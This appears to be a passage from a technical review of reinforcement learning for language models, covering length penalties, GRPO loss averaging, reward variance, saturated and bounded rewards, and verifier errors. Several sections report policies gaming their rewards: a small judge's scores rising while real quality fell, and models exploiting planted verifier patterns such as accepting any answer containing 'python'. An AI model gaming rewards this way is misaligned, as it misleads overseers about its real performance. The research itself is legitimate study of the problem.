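The penalty that produced these results is weak. For chat, Li and colleagues set α to 0.00133, so an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. A gap that small cannot outweigh a clear difference in quality. The penalty probably works because the rewards saturate. The training code passes the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score through a curve that flattens out near 1. Once the policy's answers score well above the reference, all eight rewards in a group can be close to 1, and then even a tiny penalty determines their order. GRPO's division by the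 standard deviation enlarges the penalty's effect, just as it can enlarge the effect of a tiny bonus for length.

Multiplying the reward also avoids a problem with subtracting a length penalty. If every answer in a group is wrong and scores 0, subtracting a penalty gives the shortest one the highest reward, so the policy learns to give up quickly. Multiplying leaves all the scores at 0, so the shortest answer gains no advantage. Li and colleagues tested subtracted penalties of different strengths, and all of them lowered the task reward.

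Groups in which every answer is right are still a problem, because their rescaled rewards differ only by length. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so some of the longer right answers must get negative advantages, however small α is. The researchers discard groups in which every answer gets the top reward. For the remaining groups, they choose the largest α that gives a top-scoring answer of average length a non-negative advantage at least 99.9% of the time.

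### When the loss favours length

Answers can grow longer even when the reward comes from a verifier, which has no learned preference for length. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. They attribute this kind of growth to the policy writing ever longer reasoning for a slightly better chance of being correct. Another possible cause is the way GRPO averages the loss over tokens.

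GRPO as defined in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by the response's length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. The update discourages each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.005 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.0005. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the policy therefore drifts towards long wrong answers. Among right answers, the short ones get stronger reinforcement. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the net effect should then depend on how often the policy succeeds, with low accuracy lengthening responses and high accuracy shortening them.

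Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a verifier, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length. Answers lengthened at first in both runs. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward's rise had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter. Both runs used the same reward, so the algorithm must have caused the difference. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the division by length. The researchers found the same division by length in five popular open-source PPO implementations, so switching from GRPO to PPO would not necessarily remove the effect.

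An alternative is to give every token in the group equal weight. A 2,000-token answer then has ten times the total influence of a 200-token one with the same advantage. When wrong answers are longer than right ones, the discouraging part of the update outweighs the encouraging part, which *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes as a systematic negative bias. The derivation by Liu, Chen and colleagues suggests, however, that long answers ought to have more total influence, because adding up the token terms and dividing by a fixed constant gives an update that matches the true gradient of the expected reward on average. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, which uses such a constant, has less bias but higher gradient variance.

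In a later comparison, *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found neither averaging rule better overall. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and changed only the averaging. Equal weight per token gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly higher peak accuracy, while equal weight per response gave Qwen3-1.7B higher final accuracy (46.1% against 43.5% on one set). They attribute the difference to answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, so giving long ones less weight does more harm. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap in length between wrong and right answers, which makes equal weight per token unstable. The researchers propose averaging over tokens separately among the right and the wrong answers, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each group. This gave the best or nearly the best final accuracy in all four settings.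 They measured accuracy and stability but not how much padding each rule produces.

The evidence that the averaging affects accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it affects length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reran its experiments with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same performance trends. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the length bias as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, but more pronounced in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Wu and colleagues used GSPO, so their longer answers may come partly from the loss and not only from the rubrics.

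A biased reward and a biased loss both make responses longer during training, but the rewards and advantages of individual responses can help tell them apart. If the reward is biased, longer responses get higher advantages than shorter ones of the same quality. If only the loss is biased, the advantages show no such pattern, but wrong answers may grow longer than right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this gap for Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO's averaging. The gap alone is weak evidence of a biased loss, because hard problems also lead to long and wrong answers. The direct test is to change the averaging while keeping the reward fixed.

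### When the extra length is useful

Cutting length can also remove work that the policy needs. Wu and colleagues evaluated their document-reading model on CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks and counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. They tried two changes to the reward. The first penalised long reasoning before the answer, with a penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and rose until it cancelled the reward at 16,000. The second gave half the reward's weight to meeting every criterion at once.

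| Training | CL-bench accuracy | Median reasoning (tokens) | Median answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Standard rubric reward | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| With length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Half the weight on meeting every criterion | 22.8% | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The penalty cut accuracy from 24.6% to 20.9%, which is below the level before reinforcement learning. With 1,899 tasks, the sampling error of each score is about one percentage point, so this drop is less likely to be noise than the 1.8-point gain from standard training. The model also shortened its reasoning much more than it needed to avoid the penalty. The median length fell to 4,012 tokens, which is half the length at which the penalty began and just over half the previous median.

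The result is therefore good evidence that the model needed much of its original reasoning, but weaker evidence that the growth from 7,626 to 10,481 tokens produced the gain, since the run with the longest reasoning gained nothing. The result is not evidence about the growth of the answers, because the penalty applied only to the reasoning.

The form of the penalty may also have contributed to the loss. Li and colleagues compared their rescaling with a fixed length limit, testing a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500 and the harder competition problems of AIME 2024.

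| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Mean tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Rescaled reward | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed limit removed about three quarters of the tokens on both tests. Accuracy fell by less than a point on MATH500 but by 8.5 points on AIME, so the model needed the removed text on the harder problems but mostly not on the easier ones. The rescaling compares each answer with others to the same problem, so answers to hard problems can be longer. It shortened the reasoning without reducing accuracy on either test. Nobody has yet applied it to the CL-bench model, so it is unclear from the 20.9% whether a milder penalty would have kept the gain.

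A length penalty that adapts to each problem can still reduce accuracy. One method in the same comparison bases its penalty on the difference between an answer's length and the group's average, divided by the spread of the lengths. On easy problems the answers have nearly equal lengths, so a few extra tokens bring a heavy penalty. The method's stronger setting lowered MATH500 accuracy to 60.5% but left AIME accuracy at 41.3%. In one example, the model reduced a problem about rotating a complex number to a single line of algebra and got it wrong.

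### Telling padding from useful length

**Tokens per correct answer** is the mean length divided by the accuracy. A rising value means length is growing faster than accuracy. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 6,600 tokens per correct answer after ordinary GRPO and 2,700 after training with the rescaled reward. The measure can mislead on its own, because it also falls when a policy abandons hard problems early. On AIME, the fixed limit gives the lowest value, about 10,500 tokens against 19,900 for rescaling, but solves far fewer problems. The measure is reliable only alongside accuracy, preferably with results separated by difficulty.

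**Comparison at equal length** tests whether the trained policy's answers are better than other answers of the same length. The 20-token bands and AlpacaEval's length-controlled score both do this. It suits chat, where a judge may reward length for its own sake, but it can hide real gains in reasoning. If a policy solves more problems because it checks its work, the checking takes extra tokens, and comparing only answers of equal length removes part of the improvement. A fairer test for reasoning gives the untrained policy the same token budget, for example by letting it make several attempts and take a majority vote.

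**Longer responses to problems the policy already solves** are harder to explain by gains in accuracy, since the answers were already correct. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt and found that its responses kept growing as training continued. The report attributes this growth to a loss that gives longer sequences more credit, but the measurement doesn't establish the cause. If every response to a question is correct, GRPO's advantages for that question are zero, so the tendency to write more would have to carry over from other questions.

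**A matched run with a mild length penalty** comes closest to measuring how much length a task needs. If this second run, from the same starting model, reaches the same score with half the tokens, as Qwen3-8B did on Arena-Hard-Auto, the other half were unnecessary. If the score falls, either the length was useful or the penalty was too crude, and telling which requires runs at several penalty strengths.

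## What happens when the reward's range is compressed or capped?

Compressing or capping a reward can slow or stop training, even when worse responses never score higher than better ones. But some developers bound their rewards on purpose, and in several experiments this prevented a collapse in quality.

### Why small differences slow training

Take a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the average reward with respect to one response's logit is

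probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

If every response the policy is likely to write scores close to the average, the gradient for each response is small. A very high score for a response the policy almost never writes adds little, because the gradient is also multiplied by the response's probability. The squared gradients sum to at most the reward variance, so the training signal is weak when the variance is low.

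Razin and colleagues extend this argument to language models that generate text token by token. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance here is measured over the initial policy's responses and averaged over the training prompts. If it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink with the variance, as the gradient does. Otherwise, a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly.

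The bound applies to any reward used to measure progress, including the true reward. Although low variance guarantees slow training, training can still be slow, or fail to improve anything of value, when variance is high. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant is not an easy fix, because the gradient is estimated from samples. Doubling the rewards quadruples their variance, but it also doubles the noise in the estimated gradient, and when the true gradient is tiny the noise may dominate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results. They suggest drawing more samples per prompt, or training reward models to leave wider margins between good and bad responses, but they treat the best remedy as an open question.

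### How an accurate reward model can be the worse teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it puts no lower limit on their variance. Razin and colleagues use this to construct two reward models for the simplified policy. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The second scores one good response far above the rest and ranks almost every other pair wrongly, so its accuracy is at most 0.2% when there are a thousand possible responses. Training with the first model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. With the second, the time needed is at most inversely proportional to the good response's initial probability.

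The result does not apply to best-of-N sampling, which selects only the highest-scoring response. For that method, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

Variance also depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each single out a different good response. A policy that sometimes writes the first response but almost never writes the second will learn quickly with the first reward model and very slowly with the second. The second model would work better for a policy with the opposite habits. Ranking reward models without considering the policy can therefore lead to a poor choice.

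To test these claims, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of responses. Some pairs came from Pythia-2.8B, the policy they were about to train, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by various models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores while preserving their order.

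| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

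All the rewards were put on a common scale, which would have undone compression by a constant factor, so the compression must have been uneven. The researchers trained with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward but does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

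Six models are a small sample for a correlation, and the squeezed reward, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, strongly influences the negative correlation. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can relate to the gain differently in another set of reward models. Among the five proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The squeezed reward is the more convincing evidence, because it produced a smaller gain than the proxies despite ranking every pair correctly.

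The proxies' lead was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the initial policy.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in proxy reward. It did not produce the largest rise in true reward because it was too inaccurate. The reward model that gave the best true reward varied by policy, as the theory predicts.

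GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but this cancels only constant compression, so other compression can still affect it. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO in practice.

### Ceilings and floors in right-or-wrong rewards

When a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the spread of the rewards depends only on the policy's success rate *p* on the problem:

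standard deviation = √(*p*(1 − *p*))

This is largest when the policy solves the problem half the time and zero when it always or never solves it. The table also gives the chance that all 16 responses in a group receive the same reward, in which case they provide no learning signal for GRPO.

| Success rate | Standard deviation | Chance of 16 equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.003% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.40 | 3% |
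| 95% or 5% | 0.22 | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.10 | 85% |

Most of the learning signal disappears late in training. A policy whose pass rate rises from 50% to 80% keeps most of its signal, but one that reaches 99% gets none from most groups. A lenient verifier causes the same plateau at a lower level of real skill.

The remaining mistakes on a nearly solved problem may still be worth learning from, but ordinary sampling rarely finds them. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made them easier to reach by training the model to continue from partial wrong solutions instead of starting from the question alone. They sampled 128 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. On 2,147 problems, the model was right at least 121 times but not every time. For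 each of these, the researchers cut off one wrong solution at nine different points and measured how often the model still reached the right answer from each. They trained from the point where it succeeded closest to half the time.

| Training problems | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
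| The same problems with flawed beginnings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems with about 50% success | 44.0% |

Ordinary training on the same problems gained almost nothing, so the useful signal must have come from the flawed beginnings. The exact cutting point mattered little. Aiming for 25% or 75% success gave 44.2% and 43.9%, respectively. This fits the formula, since the standard deviation at those rates is still 0.43. Cutting every wrong solution in half, without measuring anything, gave 44.3%.

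The training also changed how the model continues a partly written solution. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the starting model. The first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the starting model. The trained model was apparently more likely to abandon earlier reasoning, whether or not it was sound.

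Reward spread alone does not explain why adding the 2,898 MATH problems that the model had not yet mastered lowered the average from 44.5% to 42.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these problems soon became saturated and diluted the rest, but they did not test this. The study covers only one small model and mathematics. Its method cannot use the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts.

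### Why restoring the spread is not enough

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang and colleagues tested whether zero variance is the only obstacle, in which case any difference in reward within a group would remove it. They used about 4,300 problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, and compared several ways of restoring non-zero advantages. One was to have the model deliberately write two wrong solutions in each group of eight. They averaged the scores over eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

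| Change to the training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Right solutions with the final answer replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Three imaginary zero scores added to the group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| A reward model's score added to the verifier's | 29.6 | 40.2 |

Replacing the final answer was the worst option for both models. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a sound derivation with a wrong final answer teaches the policy to avoid sound derivations. The larger model's MATH500 score fell from 67.2 before training to 54.2.

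The imaginary zeros make all the real advantages positive and equal, so the update reinforces everything the policy wrote and gives no information about what to avoid. This helped the smaller model, but with the larger one, adding one, two, three or eight zeros always gave a lower average than ordinary GRPO. Unlike an imaginary zero, a complete wrong solution contains the kind of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, so its negative advantage discourages that reasoning.

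The evidence suggests that the benefit comes from informative failures rather than altered statistics, though its size varies between models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deliberately wrong solutions raised the average only from 25.0 to 25.6. Qwen3-4B gained three points from ordinary GRPO, even though its problems were supposedly saturated. Some failures probably reappeared during training, because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight test attempts right about two times in three.

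Saturation also spreads as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues checked for it repeatedly during one run and found that 443 more problems had become saturated by step 80. Sorting the problems once before training therefore misses many that saturate later.

### When every response scores zero

A reward floor removes the training signal from groups in the same way, and a training rule can create such a floor even on problems the policy can solve. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-7B by giving zero reward to any response over a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens, even if it was correct. Early in training, all 16 responses scored zero on about half of the prompts.

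The policy therefore learned mainly from problems it could already solve with short responses. Later, the reward ceiling became the main constraint, with all 16 responses scoring 1 on nearly 40% of the prompts. Response length settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to easy prompts.

Their remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups with equal rewards and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Response length then fell quickly before rising again as the policy learned to use its full length allowance on harder problems. The discarded groups contribute nothing to the update, but the harder problems return once the policy can sometimes solve them within the limit.

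Higher variance in the advantages is not necessarily better. In the same study, tightening the length limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens raised their average variance from 0.29 to 0.40, but accuracy on AIME 2024 declined under GRPO. Much of the added variance came from responses that the limit had cut off. Normalising over the whole batch instead of each group recovered about three points of accuracy at a similar response length.

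### Bounding a reward on purpose

A learned reward model has no natural ceiling, and its highest scores are often its least reliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend limiting them. Their method passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

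The reference score is the reward model's score for a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. The formula gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference response. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the differences between their scores are near zero, where the curve is steepest. As the policy's scores rise, the curve flattens, and further increases add less and less to the reward.

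The researchers tested whether bounding the reward helps by training Gemma2-2B with PPO and replacing any score above a ceiling, such as 5.0, with the ceiling itself. They measured how often a judge model rated the trained model's responses above the starting model's. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward but improved this win rate. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

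In a second set of runs, Fu and colleagues compared reward curves of different shapes. One curve was nearly flat at first, rose steeply about three points above the reference score and then levelled off. It gave lower win rates early on and reward hacking later. Curves centred on the reference score did better than uncentred ones. From these results, they conclude that a reward should grow quickly at first and then flatten gradually.

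Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the mean did not help. After one epoch, the resulting policy won 0.0% of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons with its own starting model, compared with 0.1% for the policy trained on raw scores. Rescaling the scores between the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%, and the sigmoid gave 70.8%. Clipping probably failed because its limits depend on the mean score, so they rise if the policy's scores rise, whereas the sigmoid's reference stays fixed.

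A win rate of 0.1% means the baseline had collapsed. One of its responses was a nearly meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. These runs used a KL coefficient of only 0.005. A stronger KL penalty also helped, so a better-tuned baseline would probably have narrowed the gap.

Fu and colleagues offer two explanations for the benefit. The first is that high scores are poor evidence of quality. The reward model's predicted chance that a response beats the reference followed the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, but less reliably above that. The second is that large rewards cause wide variation in the targets for the value model, which PPO trains to predict rewards. This destabilises the value model's predictions and the advantages calculated from them.

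If the second explanation is right, the sigmoid should help less under GRPO, which has no value model, and the experimental results are consistent with this. With Llama-3.1-8B and GRPO, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while the sigmoid run ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw-score run ended slightly higher than the sigmoid run, at 84% compared with 81%.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is another likely reason. Suppose three responses score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the first and last from 2 to about 0.016, but the division restores most of it, so the top response's advantage falls only from +1.22 to +1.00. Under GRPO, a bounded reward therefore limits the influence of high scores much less than the sigmoid alone would.

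### When a flat region helps

Razin and colleagues show that flattening the reward can prevent learning, and Fu and colleagues show that it can prevent reward hacking. These results are compatible because the bound on training time holds for any measure of progress, including the true reward multiplied by −1. Low variance in the proxy reward therefore limits how fast the true reward can fall as well as how fast it can rise. Flattening slows useful learning where the proxy still separates better responses from worse ones, but it helps prevent reward hacking where the remaining differences in proxy reward are mostly error.

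Where the reward flattens therefore matters more than whether it does. The squeezed reward in the Pythia experiment ranked responses perfectly but separated the policy's responses poorly from the first step. The sigmoid, by contrast, is steepest where the policy starts and flattens in the range where the scores had stopped predicting the judge's preferences. Finding that range requires an outside measure of quality, because the reward model's scores alone don't show where they become unreliable.

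This reasoning does not support capping the reward from a correct verifier. A score of 1 from such a verifier is trustworthy, so making the top rewards equal does not protect the policy from anything.

Bounding a learned reward also has a limited benefit. Fu and colleagues found that bounding it with a sigmoid had little effect on the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less. This resembles Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a KL penalty acted like stopping early.

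Under GRPO, a reward curve that flattens at the top also gives more influence to any small bias that enters the reward after the curve is applied. This probably increased the influence of the length penalty that Li and colleagues added on purpose.

### Several rewards, one of them saturated

Developers often add several rewards, for example one for correctness and one for placing the answer in the required tags. The format reward is usually easy and approaches its ceiling early, but it can still interfere with learning correctness. Suppose that in a group of four responses, only one is correct, and it is the only one with a misplaced tag. With equal weights, every response has a total reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct answer.

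GDPO, a method that normalises each reward separately before adding them, doesn't help in this case. The correct response gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for format, which again add up to zero.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum. They first normalise each reward within the group and then multiply its advantage by

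original weight × (1 − *s*)^γ

Here *s* is the reward's average over the whole batch as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 1 and equal original weights, a format reward averaging 0.95 gets a new weight of 0.05, and a correctness reward averaging 0.40 gets 0.60. In the example, the correct response then gets an advantage of +0.95 and the others get −0.32, before a final normalisation over the batch.

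The adjustment can therefore change which responses the update encourages. Suppose a response's format advantage is three times as large as its correctness disadvantage. With the averages above, its total advantage becomes negative once γ exceeds ln 3 / ln 12, or about 0.44.

In mathematics, the method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME 2024. In coding, the gains reached 2.3%. The easier rewards stayed close to the levels they had already reached. The main mathematics comparisons use a single training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

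Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between a reward's average and its maximum is not necessarily room for improvement. Suppose a length checker wrongly rejects a fifth of acceptable responses. Even if every response meets the limit, the average reward stays near 0.8, so with γ = 1 the length reward keeps a fifth of its original weight. Its remaining variation comes entirely from the checker's mistakes, and normalising the length reward separately enlarges that variation in every group where it occurs.

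## Are systematic reward errors worse than random ones?

A length checker that wrongly rejects a fifth of acceptable responses may do so at random, or it may reject exactly those that contain a table. The error rate is the same, but a policy can learn to avoid only the systematic rejections, by leaving out tables. In experiments with deliberately introduced errors, random errors have mostly slowed training. Systematic errors sometimes only slow it too, but when they reward wrong answers they can also stop progress early or destroy abilities that the policy had before training.

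### Random flips and Youden's J

Youden's J condenses a verifier's two error rates into one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which equals the average reward gap in El Mansouri and colleagues' model of random flips. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate, and one with a negative J accepts wrong responses at a higher rate.

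Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for training with GRPO. They divide the responses to a prompt into right and wrong ones and assume that the chance of an error depends only on this division. The average advantage of a right response then exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is the share of wrong responses, it changes at a rate proportional to

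−(J / standard deviation) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong responses eventually disappear, and noise only slows this. If J is 0, the policy doesn't systematically improve or decline. If J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the verdicts at different rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below. This is good evidence that the sign of J determines the direction of learning, but weaker evidence that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy, because the runs lasted only two epochs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the runs with a J of 0.3 ended at 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the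 mix of errors, compared with 20.8 for clean verdicts.

The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, random flips act like a larger penalty coefficient β, so the noisy run settles closer to the reference model no matter how long it trains.

### Why the reported tolerance varies

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested whether it matters which verdicts flip together. They trained Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, using 16 responses per group. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed. They flipped test results in four patterns, each with a probability of 10%. The table gives the best reward on 90 held-out problems, which they scored without flips.

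| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for every response | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All of one response's results | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips of single responses or single results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but the pattern was the same in both models.

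The four patterns change a response's average reward equally, so the difference must come from how the errors combine within a group. Suppose that only one of 16 responses is right and that rewards are 1 or 0. With clean verdicts, the right response's advantage is +3.9. If all the verdicts in a group flip together one time in ten, the advantages reverse in those cases and the right response's average falls to +3.1. If each verdict flips separately at the same rate, the verifier typically accepts one or two of the 15 wrong responses. These share the credit with the right response, whose average advantage falls to about +2.3.

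This explains why policies can tolerate high rates of whole-group flips. With Qwen3-8B, Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of less than 1 point at rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, measured over two late evaluations. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best reward fell by 8 points at a rate of 40% and by 30 points at 50%, where J is 0. At 50%, the policy still improved from 0.487 to 0.599. One part of the reward, a penalty for omitting the code block, remained uncorrupted, so the policy could still learn the format.

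Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed all the verdicts on some mathematics questions. With 40% of questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% for clean verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% affected, although J was 0.4, where theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so other model families may be less tolerant than the literature suggests. Some labels counted as wrong in earlier noise tests may also have been right, as a later section discusses.

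With some training setups, random reward errors can lower a model's final score instead of only slowing its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without clipping, and independent reward flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so Gupta and Joshi suspect that the setup caused part of the drop.

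More computation may not recover the loss. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It introduced false positives and false negatives and varied the number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with more responses, which brought sharply diminishing returns. This is a practical warning, but it tests *Rate or Fate?* only indirectly, because more responses make the estimate of each update more precise without raising J, whereas the theory predicts recovery through more updates.

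Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. These judges' mistakes can depend on what the program contains. Qwen3-8B reached a best reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. It reached 0.817 when 40% of groups were flipped at random. With the smaller judge, the reward on held-out problems peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores on the training problems kept rising, which looks like reward hacking. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct code written by the policies trained with them, but the smaller judge's approvals were more often wrong. The judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made, and each had only one run. Separating the effects of number and kind requires an experiment in which researchers introduce the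 errors themselves.

### Planted patterns in decimal arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of systematic error to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on a task from the Reasoning Gym library, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four responses per problem. The researchers also scored every response with the error-free verifier, but didn't use those scores for training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 new problems after training.

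| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects 20% of right answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random: rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without one | 85.1 | 84.6 |
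| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

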